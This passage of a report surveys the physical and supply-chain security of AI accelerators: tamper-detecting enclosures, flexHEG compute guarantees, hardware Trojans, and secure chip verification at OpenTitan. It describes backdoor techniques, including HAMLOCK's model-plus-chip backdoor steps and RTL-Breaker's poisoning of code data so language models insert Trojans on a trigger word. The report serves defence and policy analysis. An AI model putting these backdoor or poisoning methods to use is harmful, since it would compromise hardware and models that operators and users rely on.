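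Moving fans also change the reflections. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes how an adjustable reflecting surface can make the detector more sensitive and reliable. The system can also be fitted to existing servers and set up again after a repair. Petrie and Aarne caution that the prototype they reviewed had been tested only with metallic probes, so an attacker using other materials might evade detection more easily.

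### Heat and liquid cooling

A tamper-resistant enclosure has to let the chip's heat escape without giving an attacker a way in. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and Frore Systems' *As AI Data Centers -- on Earth and eventually in Space* (2025) lists 1,950 watts for the B200's successor, Rubin.

One option is to put the protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate. The extra temperature depends on how much the layer resists the flow of heat:

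extra temperature = heat in watts × thermal resistance

A layer with a resistance of 0.005°C per watt would make a B200 about 6°C hotter and a Rubin GPU nearly 10°C hotter. Frore, which sells cooling plates, claims that running Blackwell GPUs about 6°C cooler increased their output by 10% (Tom's Hardware, *Frore shows off LiquidJet Nexus coldplate for Nvidia Vera Rubin*, 2026). If heating them by the same amount has a similar opposite effect, even this thin layer could reduce a B200's output by about a tenth.

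The other option is to enclose the cooling plate as well, so air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest pushing air through metal-coated foam that has no straight path into the enclosure, and using a radio system to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, a closed loop could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. These are design ideas, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that adapting existing enclosures to AI chips may take substantial work. Testing them may also be difficult without the chip designers' help.

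### Repairs and false alarms

A sealed enclosure is safest if nobody ever opens it, but someone may have to when an accelerator fails. If each GPU has a 1% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight GPUs has about an 8% chance of at least one failure that year, and a rack of 72 has about a 52% chance.

The operator could include spare GPUs and leave broken ones inside the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne expect this to work better in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs communicate through central switches, than in Google's TPU networks, where a broken chip interrupts the route between its neighbours. Smaller enclosures avoid some of these problems, but they must fit each type of accelerator more closely.

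False alarms are a more serious problem if the response destroys the hardware. Suppose an operator has 100,000 accelerators in separate enclosures, and each enclosure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in a year:

100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100 false alarms a year

At about two alarms a week and an assumed $30,000 per accelerator, the operator would lose $3 million of hardware a year. This is only 0.1% of the fleet's value, but each alarm could also interrupt a training run that uses thousands of other chips.

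Even this rate requires extremely reliable sensors. A sensor that takes one reading a second takes about 31.5 million a year, so it could give a false alarm only once in 31.5 billion readings. A sensor that must respond within a millisecond would need about a thousand times as many readings, so its false alarm rate per reading would have to be about a thousand times lower.

Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce false alarms, but an attacker would then have to disable only one of them. Petrie and Aarne instead propose a network of sensors that can each trigger the response alone, so that there is no single point of failure. This would increase false alarms. If each sensor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm per year, a fleet of 100,000 enclosures would have about 1,000 false alarms a year with ten sensors per enclosure, compared with 100 with one.

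A cheaper response is to erase the keys and leave the accelerator intact. Someone could install new keys after confirming that nobody had tampered with it. This protects a customer's data from a thief, but it may not stop an owner who wants to keep using the accelerator without its restrictions.

### The flexHEG proposal

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposed way to check or limit how companies and states use accelerators. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) described an early version that included a mesh like those used for FIPS 140 and a mechanism to disable the chip after tampering. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the idea for the British research agency ARIA in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

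Each accelerator, or group of accelerators, would share an enclosure with a second chip called the guarantee processor. Data and instructions would pass through this processor on their way in and out. If two countries agreed to limit the computing used to train any one model, one country's guarantee processors could count the operations their accelerators perform, combine the counts across a cluster and sign a statement that the total is below the limit. The other country could check the statement without seeing the model.

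Tamper evidence could be enough for checking past use, since inspectors would find out if someone had opened many of the enclosures. Enforcing a rule about future use is harder because the owner could try to cut the guarantee processor out. The enclosure would then have to disable the accelerator permanently before the owner succeeded. The designers propose doing this by applying an excessive voltage or blowing large numbers of antifuses inside the chip. Antifuses would have to be part of the chip's original design, so they could not protect existing accelerators.

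The tamper alarm would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could use the processor to destroy accelerators remotely. Changing the rules could require signatures from several parties, so no country could impose new limits alone.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but expect early versions may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, but they cannot estimate what this would cost per device. That cost matters because stealing a model may require opening only one enclosure, while a large secret training run would require opening many.

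Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that designing physical defences is a less established science than cryptography and that such defences are harder to prove correct. They suggest testing the self-disabling mechanism on a random sample, perhaps one device in a thousand. Countries that distrust each other's designs could also put one enclosure inside another. In their example, this might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's price.

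*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes using guards, access controls and inspections rather than relying only on seals or physically derived keys. This could work with existing accelerators and parts already on sale, but inspectors would need continuing access to the site.

### Prototypes and tests

A prototype shown at the security conference BSides Las Vegas in 2025 was designed to use commercially available products to destroy a GPU after tampering. It addresses how to respond to tampering, but an enclosure also needs sensors that trigger the response in time and almost never by mistake.

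TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h claims that the company's product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but gives no test results. PL Network reports that another team has shown prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum, also without published results.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more demanding test, planned as an 18-month project with 16 H100s running real work. A government-funded institute will plan the attacks, including physical tampering, without showing Lucid the plan first, and the results will be published even if the defences fail. Lucid acknowledges that 16 GPUs are far smaller than a frontier cluster and that extending the system to 100,000 accelerators is an unsolved problem.

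## Could a chip be altered before it is delivered?

People who design, manufacture or ship an accelerator could alter it before the customer receives it, and some changes would be very hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from simulated circuits and small designs. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in a data-centre accelerator, but attackers have tampered with other devices while they were being shipped to buyers.

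### Trigger and payload

A hardware Trojan usually has a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which then does the damage. Until the condition occurs, the chip behaves normally and passes ordinary tests.

Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes a Trojan that researchers at the University of Florida hid in a building block of encryption hardware. When three particular bytes arrive in a row, the Trojan starts leaking the secret key through a status light, one bit at a time.

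Three bytes can take about 16.8 million values, so random data has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching the trigger in any clock cycle. A simulation of a million cycles would set off the Trojan only about 6% of the time. A finished chip reading a billion random bytes a second would set it off about 60 times a second, so a Trojan in a real product would need a longer trigger to stay hidden. With an eight-byte trigger, an accidental match would take nearly 600 years on average.

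*SenTrojan* (2026) distinguishes Trojans that add logic gates from those that change the physical properties of existing transistors.

### From design file to delivered server

A dishonest supplier could hide a Trojan in a circuit block that several companies then use in their chips. A buyer's engineers can inspect the block before manufacture, but automated tools may not help much on large designs. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) generated Trojan-like circuits in designs of realistic size, and leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them.

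An attacker can also alter a chip through the software used to design it, especially now that engineers use language models to write circuit code. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called RTL-Breaker, in which an attacker plants poisoned examples in public collections of code. A model trained on these examples adds a Trojan when an engineer's request contains a certain rare word. The code is valid and can pass functional checks, so to catch the Trojan an engineer would have to notice circuitry that nobody requested.

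The designer then sends the finished layout to a factory, which uses it to make masks, the stencils for printing the circuits. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that one employee with access to the files could change the layout without help. An intruder who intercepts the transfer could also change it. The designer could find the change only by examining finished chips.

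During packaging, a company joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which usually come from a different manufacturer. An altered stack in an H100 would hold unencrypted model weights, but it could only send them out through another component. The customer can't inspect the stacks without opening the package, so any check has to happen before the package is sealed.

A circuit board is easier to inspect than a chip, but *SenTrojan* notes that researchers have studied board tampering less than chip tampering. In the best-known accusation, which is still disputed, Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese intelligence had ordered subcontractors to plant malicious chips on Supermicro's server boards. Supermicro strongly denied this. A follow-up in the Los Angeles Times, *Hacked Supermicro hardware is found in a U.S. telecom company's server* (2018), reports an implant in a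 network connector. It relies mainly on one named expert, whose firm had scanned the telecom company's data centres, and does not name the company.

Tampering after a product leaves its maker is better documented. In October 2026, the French company Ledger confirmed that someone had put implants in its hardware wallets, small devices that protect cryptocurrency keys. According to The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units as MediaMarkt suspends sales* (2026), the implant records the owner's recovery phrase during set-up and sends it over the mobile network. It doesn't alter the security chip. Outside researchers put the thefts at more than $86 million, a figure Ledger has not verified.

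Governments can also gain access to hardware in transit. US authorities hid location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they suspected were going to China illegally, according to a Reuters report cited by Fortune (2025). *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) adds that some trackers were inside the servers. Someone with the same access could have installed something more harmful.

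### HAMLOCK: half in the model, half in the chip

Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, consider a manufacturer that receives a customer's model and builds a chip to run it. The manufacturer can alter both. The simplest version of the attack works like this:

1. The attacker picks one neuron in the model's first layer and sets its weights to zero except in a patch of three by three pixels, so the rest of the picture no longer affects it.
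2. The attacker adjusts the neuron so that a chosen pattern in the patch gives a high output and normal pictures give a low one.
3. A circuit on the chip reads a single bit of that output, its sign, to detect the pattern.
4. A second circuit then increases the exponent of the score for the attacker's chosen answer by enough to make it exceed all the others.

A harder-to-find version uses three neurons in different layers and acts only if all three outputs are high. It succeeded on 93% to 100% of pictures with the pattern, while the one-neuron version succeeded on all of them. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. The circuits added at most 0.1% to the chip's area. They raised power use by up to 3.4% on one highly compact design, but by less than 0.05% on the others.

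Checks of the model miss the attack because the model by itself gives the right answers. A tool called Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small pattern that changes a model's answer, but no pattern does so here without the altered hardware. Retraining leaves the altered neuron in place because pictures with the pattern already get correct answers. Two tests that examined only the inputs and outputs did little better than guessing, even when the model ran on the altered hardware.

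The researchers designed the circuits with commercial tools but did not manufacture a chip. They also ran no hardware tests for Trojans, arguing that such tests would be impractical against a circuit this small.

HAMLOCK is less suited to data-centre GPUs, and Amgain and colleagues exclude commercial GPUs from their study. The altered neuron always runs on the same circuit in a chip built for one model, but on a programmable accelerator the attacker also has to control the software that assigns the work. A GPU maker usually doesn't know which models its customers will run, and would have to alter those models' weights too. Co-author Swarup Bhunia told Help Net Security that the method should extend to language models on specialised chips, which the team is now studying.

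### Arithmetic that wears out early

An attacker can also sabotage a chip without adding any circuitry. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that swaps wires inside the adders that make up a multiplier.

An adder gives the same sum whichever way its three input bits are connected, but the connections affect which transistors wear out. One type of transistor ages while its input is 0, and it switches more slowly as it ages. If one bit is 0 far more often than the others, the attacker can connect it to a transistor on the multiplier's slowest path. There are only six ways to connect three bits, so a computer can try them all and choose the most damaging.

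The altered multiplier gives correct results when new and passes the factory's tests. In simulations of an 8-bit multiplier, rewiring every adder on the slowest path added 29% to its delay after four years, compared with normal ageing. In a faster type of multiplier, it added 48%. Eventually some results arrive too late, and the chip stores wrong values.

Chipmakers allow extra time for normal ageing, so accuracy in the simulations barely changed in the early years. After four years, the average accuracy loss was 51% for image models, 26% for models that process graphs, and 14% for transformers, the type of model behind chatbots. The transformer was BERT, a small model from 2018, so the 14% figure is weak evidence about today's large ones. An operator who noticed the errors could probably lower the chip's clock speed to give the worn circuits more time.

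### Can anyone find the change?

The most direct check is to strip a chip, photograph its layers and compare the images with the design or with a trusted sample, known as a golden chip. This is slow and destroys the chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that good images of the contact layer cost 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer. A golden chip from the same factory may contain the same Trojan.

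Destroying a few chips to inspect them doesn't prove that the others are unaltered. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a factory could use a separate mask to alter only part of a batch. If the factory alters 1% of a large batch and the customer takes apart ten chips at random, the chance of missing every altered chip is 0.99^10, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the customer would need to take apart about 300 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would cost $9 million, not including the cost of imaging them.

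Even good images of a chip may not show that it was altered. Chip designers build circuits from a library of standard cells, each of which does a small job such as inverting a signal. Dorschel and colleagues compared electron-microscope images of the cells in four chips made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs of cells that did different jobs but looked the same by the researchers' measure. In several of the most similar pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other.

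The researchers then changed the layout of a small processor called Ibex. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made it treat every program as fully privileged. On a real chip, an attacker might use this to bypass secure boot or read secret keys. The researchers confirmed the effect in simulation but made no chips.

Modern accelerators use processes smaller than 28 nanometres, which may make the problem worse. However, a smaller process doesn't always have more lookalike cells, since the 40-nanometre library had fewer than the older 65-nanometre one. Designers can avoid lookalike cells with little overhead once they know which ones they are.

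Testers can also compare a chip's power use or timing with that of a trusted sample. This leaves the chip intact, so they can test every chip. But no two chips are exactly alike, and the normal differences can hide a circuit as small as HAMLOCK's. A designer could add a circuit that checks for tampering, but a dishonest factory could alter that circuit too.

### Hiding the design from the factory

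Logic locking makes it harder for a factory to work out what it is altering. The designer inserts gates that depend on a secret key:

output = signal XOR key bit

The designer inverts some signals beforehand, so the chip works only if the key bits are 1 for those signals and 0 for the rest. The designer loads the key after manufacture, so the factory never needs to see it.

Logic locking doesn't protect against a supplier who put a Trojan in a block before the designer locked the chip. Locking could even create a new weakness. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) cites a 2023 paper on exploiting logic locking to attack machine-learning accelerators with a Trojan.

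Designers can also leave less empty space in the layout, since added gates need room, but swapping cells or rewiring adders needs no extra space. *TroLLoc* (2024) combines locking with a hardened layout. In a contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers tried to harden 7-nanometre layouts against three attackers, but even the best-optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

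In split manufacture, one factory makes the transistors and a second, trusted factory adds some of the wiring, so the first factory doesn't see how all the parts connect. The drawback is that two companies have to work on the same wafer, and the trusted factory must be able to complete wafers that the other started.

### Packages with several makers' dies

Split manufacture may be easier in packages that combine several dies, often called chiplets, on a silicon base that connects them. Engineers call this base an interposer, but it is unrelated to the boards of the same name that attackers place under memory modules. Different factories can make the dies and the base, so a die's manufacturer need not see the whole system.

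Combining dies from several companies also creates a new risk, because the dies share connections and memory. Knechtel and colleagues describe attacks on cache coherence, the system of messages that keeps the dies' copies of data consistent. The operating system doesn't check these messages, so a malicious die could send false ones to change memory it has no permission to access. An attacker might also use the die to infer details of a model's structure from the traffic, which is very regular when a language model runs.

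One proposal is to build security checks into the silicon base that connects the dies in a package, and to have a trusted factory make that base with an older process. Every message between dies would pass through the base, which would block anything not explicitly allowed. The reported average performance loss is about 4%. The checks would not detect a die that sends only allowed messages but computes wrong answers. The threat is also partly in the future, since most current packages combine similar dies.

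### What records of origin can show

Serial numbers can help trace a server after a sale. In November 2026, Gigabyte used them to identify a rack of 72 NVIDIA GPUs in Shanghai as one it had shipped to a Malaysian customer, according to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026).

However, labels are easy to move. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes camera images of workers using hair dryers to move serial-number stickers from real servers to empty shells. Prosecutors say the smugglers used dummy servers to fool inspectors.

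A secret key in the chip's fuses is much harder to move than a sticker, but it identifies only the chip. Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026) reports that one buyer of a tampered wallet says it arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed Ledger's authenticity check. The security chip was genuine, and the implant sat beside it. A genuine GPU on an altered board could likewise pass attestation, and so could a GPU with a Trojan added at the factory, because the factory would still give it a valid key.

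### How serious is the threat?

The argument for treating Trojans as a leading threat is that they undermine every other protection and no update can remove them. One change to a layout file could reach every chip made from it. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring because detection methods are poor. Amgain and colleagues cite documented backdoors in military-grade configurable chips and secure-boot modules, but acknowledge that such incidents have not been widely observed in AI accelerators. Accusations that makers build in kill switches are a separate matter because they concern features the maker chose to add.

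The argument against this threat is that attackers have easier options. Eclypsium changed a model's answers through a server's management hardware, without altering a chip. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes attacks that needed only an upload to a public website. In late 2022, someone published a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, and it copied files from the machines that installed it. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A Trojan takes far more preparation, and the attacker has to commit to it long before knowing what the chip will run. If someone finds it, the evidence is permanent and could ruin the factory's business.

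For most companies, the easier attacks deserve attention first. Tampering before delivery matters more for a developer that has already blocked those attacks and expects a state to target it, because a state may have the patience and factory access to alter a chip. Such an attacker would probably do better to target the small control processors than the arithmetic units. In the Ibex experiment, swapping only two cells was enough to defeat a privilege check, and unlike HAMLOCK, the attack didn't depend on knowing the victim's model.

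## Where do security requirements enter the design of a chip?

Security requirements enter a chip's design during planning, when its makers decide what the chip must protect and from whom. Engineers then turn those decisions into circuits, test the circuits, and try to keep the protections intact until the design reaches the factory. Makers of AI accelerators publish little about how they do this. The best public record comes from OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust hosted by lowRISC, which is a far smaller chip than an accelerator but also has to guard secret keys.

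### The stages and who approves them

Chip companies call their security routine a secure development lifecycle. Tehranipoor's *Security Verification* divides it into a risk assessment during planning, a security architecture, and checks before and after manufacture. Most of the checks before manufacture examine the register-transfer level (RTL), the code in which engineers describe a chip's logic. After tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, changing a circuit requires a new manufacturing run.

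The table follows the order of OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions*.

| Stage | Security task | Output | Who approves it at OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decide what to protect and from whom | Threat model and outline specification | Technical Committee |
| Architecture | Decide which parts of the chip may use each secret | Detailed specification | Technical Committee, after a security review of sensitive material |
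| RTL | Write the circuits that enforce those decisions | Complete code, with a list of secrets and defences | Security council |
| Verification | Attack the code in simulation and prove parts of it correct | Test results | Reviewers at each step, then the Technical Committee |
| Layout | Keep the defences intact in the physical circuit | Final layout | Not public |
| Tape-out | Give the whole design a last check | Sign-off checklist | Confidential by default |
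| First silicon | Repeat the tests on real chips | Test results and a list of known faults | Not stated |
| Key provisioning and shipment | Load the keys and close test access | Chips that can prove their identity | Outside the published milestones |

OpenTitan's gold and silver members have equal representation on its Technical Committee, according to the project's *Project Governance*. For intermediate steps, the engineer in charge of a block proposes that it has reached the next stage, and other reviewers can object.

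OpenTitan's milestones have no durations attached, but dates from the project give a rough idea of how long development took. lowRISC made the project public in November 2019 in *Announcing OpenTitan, the First Transparent Silicon Root of Trust* (2019). OpenTitan's *OTBN Checklist* records that in October 2022 reviewers finished checking the countermeasure tests for one block, an accelerator for public-key cryptography. Work must have started before the announcement, and the production tape-out came in 2023 at the earliest, so design and verification took more than three years. Desktop and laptop computers of the late 2010s took a similar three to four years from concept to production.

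Verification is probably the longest stage. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants, found that it takes roughly half of a project's time. The share of that time spent on security is unknown.

### From a plan to circuit code

Suppose a company decides that only the security processor on its next accelerator may read the device key, a rule the H100 also seems to have. The key is the asset, and the threat is that an attacker takes over the firmware of another control processor on the chip and uses it to try to read the key. The planners also have to decide whether to assume that the attacker has physical access to the chip. If so, engineers will later also have to test the chip against attacks that disturb its voltage or measure its power consumption.

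Architects turn the rule into a mechanism. Every request to read memory could carry a number that identifies the part of the chip that sent it, and the key's storage could check that number:

answer = key, if the request comes from the security processor

answer = 0, if it comes from anywhere else

*Security Verification in Practice*, by A R and Maitra of the chipmaker Marvell, describes a similar design, in which only an encryption engine with the right hardware ID can use a key. They derive three checks from this rule: the key must never reach an unauthorized output, only the engine may change the key, and the engine must get the key when it needs it. The third check is needed because a chip that refused every request would pass the first two but could not encrypt anything.

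Engineers then write the rule in RTL, where a mistake elsewhere in the code can defeat it. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws that organisers hid in a copy of OpenTitan's code for contestants to find. One flaw made an encryption block copy parts of its key to registers that ordinary software could read. A perfect check at the key's storage would not have stopped this, because the key had already left storage for a legitimate purpose.

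Designers can look for such mistakes using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of security flaw run by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue covered only software when it began in 2006 and added hardware in 2020. Intel, which had been analysing the root causes of its own hardware flaws since 2011, supplied much of the first hardware list. Intel has now written more than 75 entries, according to Kanuparthi and Khattri (2025), in *Raising Awareness of Hardware Security Weaknesses*.

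Each entry describes a general pattern. CWE-1232, for example, covers locks that fail when the chip changes its power state. Suppose the accelerator's start-up firmware sets which processor may read the key and then locks that setting. If later software can make the chip's reset controller clear the lock, it can change the setting and read the key. Kanuparthi and Khattri describe a similar flaw that competition organisers put into another open design. An engineer who knows the entry will ask what happens to the lock after a reset, which the original rule does not cover.

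In August 2025, MITRE updated its list of the most important hardware weaknesses, using published vulnerabilities as well as expert opinion. The vulnerability data has gaps because, according to Kanuparthi and Khattri, many reports either omit the underlying weakness or identify the wrong one.

### Checking the rule before manufacture

Ordinary tests check that a chip does what its specification requires. Such a test would confirm that the security processor can read the key, but a chip that let every processor read the key would also pass. Running more of these tests does not solve this. OpenTitan has more than 446,000 lines of design and test code and undergoes over 40,000 test runs a night, and it still needs separate methods for security.

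Linting, the least resource-intensive method, uses software to scan the code for suspicious patterns without running it. At Marvell, a security linter flagged control circuits with no defined behaviour for unexpected states, and settings that software could change immediately after a reset, before access controls took effect. It also raised false alarms about reset signals, which engineers had to check by hand. A R and Maitra recommend running the linter throughout RTL coding.

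**Information-flow tracking** looks for leaks by attaching a tag to the secret and following it through the circuit. Take a circuit that combines one bit of the key with a control signal:

output = key bit AND control

If the control signal is 0, the output is 0 whatever the key bit is, so it reveals nothing about the key and gets no tag. If the control signal is 1, the output equals the key bit and gets the key's tag. An alarm goes off when a tagged value reaches a place where the key should never be, such as a register that the host can read.

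Tracking in a simulation can find only the leaks that the simulated tests trigger. If no test sets the control signal to 1, the leak stays hidden. A R and Maitra therefore suggest starting once at least 70% of the functional tests are finished, but before the code is frozen.

An engineer also has to choose the right starting point for the analysis. In one of Marvell's trials, the tool correctly reported that outside requests could reach protected data, but those requests first had to pass an access check that the engineers had left out of the analysis. The analysis should have started before that access check.

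IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) describes a case similar to the device key example. Researchers used tracking software called Radix on the controller of OpenTitan's one-time-programmable memory, which holds data for secure boot and attestation. They wrote the security requirements as rules, found a potential leak and traced its cause. They reported the problem and proposed a fix, and the OpenTitan team issued a patch.

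In **formal property checking**, an engineer writes a statement that must always be true, such as "if the request does not come from the security processor, the answer is 0". A program searches mathematically for any sequence of inputs that makes the statement false, so the result does not depend on choosing good tests. Trying every sequence one by one would be impossible, since a 128-bit key alone has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. If the program finds a violation, it returns the exact inputs that cause it. If it proves that none exists, the statement holds for every input to the circuit as the engineer modelled it.

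The proof says nothing about paths that the statement doesn't mention. The example would still be true of a chip that sent the key out through a debugging port. A stronger requirement compares two copies of the chip that are identical except for their keys:

if only the key differs, everything that other parts of the chip can see must stay the same

This covers every path inside the model, but it is too strict because encrypted data has to depend on the key. The engineer must make an exception for encrypted data, and a badly chosen exception can hide a real leak.

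Paria and colleagues applied both kinds of formal checking to the flawed OpenTitan. Searching for forbidden flows revealed the encryption block's leak, and checking written statements revealed another block that exposed its key when software read its registers. Simulation revealed different flaws, such as a key that stayed in memory after a command to erase it.

### Simulating physical attacks

If the planners decided that the chip must resist attackers with physical access, engineers also have to check what happens when a circuit produces a wrong value. Suppose one bit records whether the key is locked, with 0 for locked and 1 for open. A single fault could unlock the key. If the chip instead uses 010110 for locked and 101001 for open, all six bits have to change at once to unlock it, and any other value can raise an alarm.

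Software and the chip's pins can't normally trigger such alarms, so testers force internal signals to wrong values in simulation, as OpenTitan's *Security Countermeasure Verification Framework* explains. OpenTitan also uses SYNFI, a tool that searches mathematically for a fault that would change a circuit's output without setting off an alarm. Another method revealed a weakness in how OpenTitan's main processor uses a second copy of itself, running alongside it, to catch errors. lowRISC fixed the weakness before tape-out.

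Engineers can look for leakage through power use by counting how many signals change in a simulated circuit. A R and Maitra tried this on the AES encryption method, using a key with 16 parts. From simulated recordings of an unprotected circuit, they recovered none of the parts with 500 recordings, seven with 1,000 and all 16 with 5,000. When they added masking, which splits the key into random pieces, they recovered none even with 10,000.

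That is a good sign but not a strong guarantee. Attackers have made millions of recordings from a real chip, as Horvath and colleagues did in BarraCUDA. But a simulated recording has no noise, so it reveals more than a real one. The Marvell engineers did not test other kinds of encryption.

OpenTitan checks its circuits with two tools. CocoAlma proves that the random pieces of a secret never come together anywhere in a circuit. PROLEAD simulates the circuit with fixed data and with random data, and looks for statistical differences between the two sets of simulations. Neither tool replaces expert judgement. OpenTitan's AES circuit passed PROLEAD's analysis, but the academic researchers who helped set up the test noticed a possible weakness in the design of the circuit's random-number generator. lowRISC replaced the generator and repeated the tests before the first production tape-out.

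### From code to a finished chip

Chip designers use software to translate RTL into logic gates, and this software can remove a defence that the designers meant to keep. It removes redundant logic to save space and power, and most defences against physical attack are redundant by design.

Masking is an example. Suppose a chip holds a key bit *k* as *a* and *b* = *k* XOR *a*, and has to replace *a* with a new random bit *r*. The designer writes:

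new piece = (b XOR r) XOR a

This gives *k* XOR *r*, and the key bit never appears on its own. But the order makes no difference to the result, so the software may choose:

new piece = (b XOR a) XOR r

After the reordering, the first step produces *k* itself, on a wire where an attacker may be able to measure it. Both orders give the same output, so both pass the functional tests. OpenTitan's engineers put barriers in the code to stop the software from reordering such steps, then check the gates as well as the RTL.

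Security also depends on layout, which sets the position of each wire. Tehranipoor lists protection against probes, lasers, optical attacks and an untrusted factory among the tasks of this stage. To protect the device key, engineers would check whether an attacker could reach the wires between the fuses and the security processor from the front or back of the chip.

Changes become difficult late in a chip's design. After OpenTitan's final code release, engineers make any further repair as a small edit to the nearly finished circuit, and this postpones tape-out.

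Once the first chips arrive, testers can check the rule on real hardware by having every other processor and memory-copying circuit request the key. They would repeat this after a reset, in low-power states and through the debugging port. These tests run far faster on real chips than in simulation, but testers can see much less of what happens inside the chip.

Physical attacks require a laboratory, and Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes tests of both engineering samples and production chips. Researchers at the German institute exposed the silicon by etching and milling, found the important circuits by the faint light from their transistors, and used lasers to cause faults. These were the first hardware tests of such faults, because lowRISC doesn't test them on its programmable prototype chips, where the results would not carry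 over reliably. Fraunhofer AISEC says the work identified vulnerabilities and ways to strengthen the chip, but its public account gives no details of either.

The rule can still fail during key provisioning. The factory loads the device key and then permanently switches the chip from its test state to its production state, which should disable the debugging features. One flaw in the competition version of OpenTitan left these features on in the production state. On a real chip, an attacker might then have read the key through the debugging port, even though the original check worked as planned.

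### What AI tools found and missed

Engineers increasingly use language models for this work. Kanuparthi and Khattri, who help run one of the hacking competitions, say that in its last two years most teams used AI tools for every flaw they submitted.

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* includes a case study on the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), a design whose code NVIDIA has published. Researchers at the University of Florida ran an automated AI workflow on one module, which receives requests to change the accelerator's settings and passes them to the accelerator's other parts. The AI listed what the module had to protect and matched it with CWE-1220, a weakness in which access control is not fine-grained enough. It then wrote a threat model, a test plan and test code, and suggested repairs.

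In simulation, the module received 31 requests and forwarded 30 to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission. The workflow labelled all 30 as security violations. The module also accepted the other request, which went to an unused address.

The 30 violations all come from one design choice, so the number makes the result look more serious than it is. Each request to the module has 50 bits: 16 for the address, 32 for the data and two for the type of request. None of them identifies the sender, and the signal that accepts requests is permanently on, so the module could not have refused any of them. This matters only if an untrusted program can reach the module, which depends on the chip around it. The researchers acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to this module. They recommend checking permission before requests reach the module or adding the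 sender's identity to each request.

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* warns that language models can invent things, but the case study does not report how many of the AI's suggestions were wrong or how much people had to correct. The case study therefore shows that AI can carry out the whole sequence of steps on a small module, but not how reliably it does so.

According to earlier studies cited by Paria and colleagues, language models that write statements for formal checking may refer to the wrong signals, misrepresent how a reset works or get the timing of events wrong. A faulty statement can be true of a flawed circuit, so Paria and colleagues checked each one before relying on it. Knechtel and colleagues describe a tool that spots weaknesses in RTL with 89% precision, so about one warning in nine is false. They found no AI tools made for packages that combine several dies,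 although large accelerators increasingly use such packages.

The strongest evidence that AI tools find real flaws comes from *Mjolnir* (2026), a system of AI agents that examines the firmware and RTL of roots of trust. The maintainers of OpenTitan, Caliptra and a related firmware project, OpenPRoT, confirmed 64 of its findings as previously unknown security bugs, 37 of them in one part of Caliptra's firmware.

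The system also rejected correct findings. The researchers tested it on 34 known bugs, all fixed too recently for the fixes to be in the models' training data. Using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the search agents found 18 of them. The review agents then dismissed eight of those as false alarms or harmless, leaving ten. Seven of the eight got no further analysis. A company could have used such a system as an extra search and gained ten findings at little risk, but it would have missed most of the bugs if it had relied on the system to approve a design.

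### What NVIDIA says about its own practice

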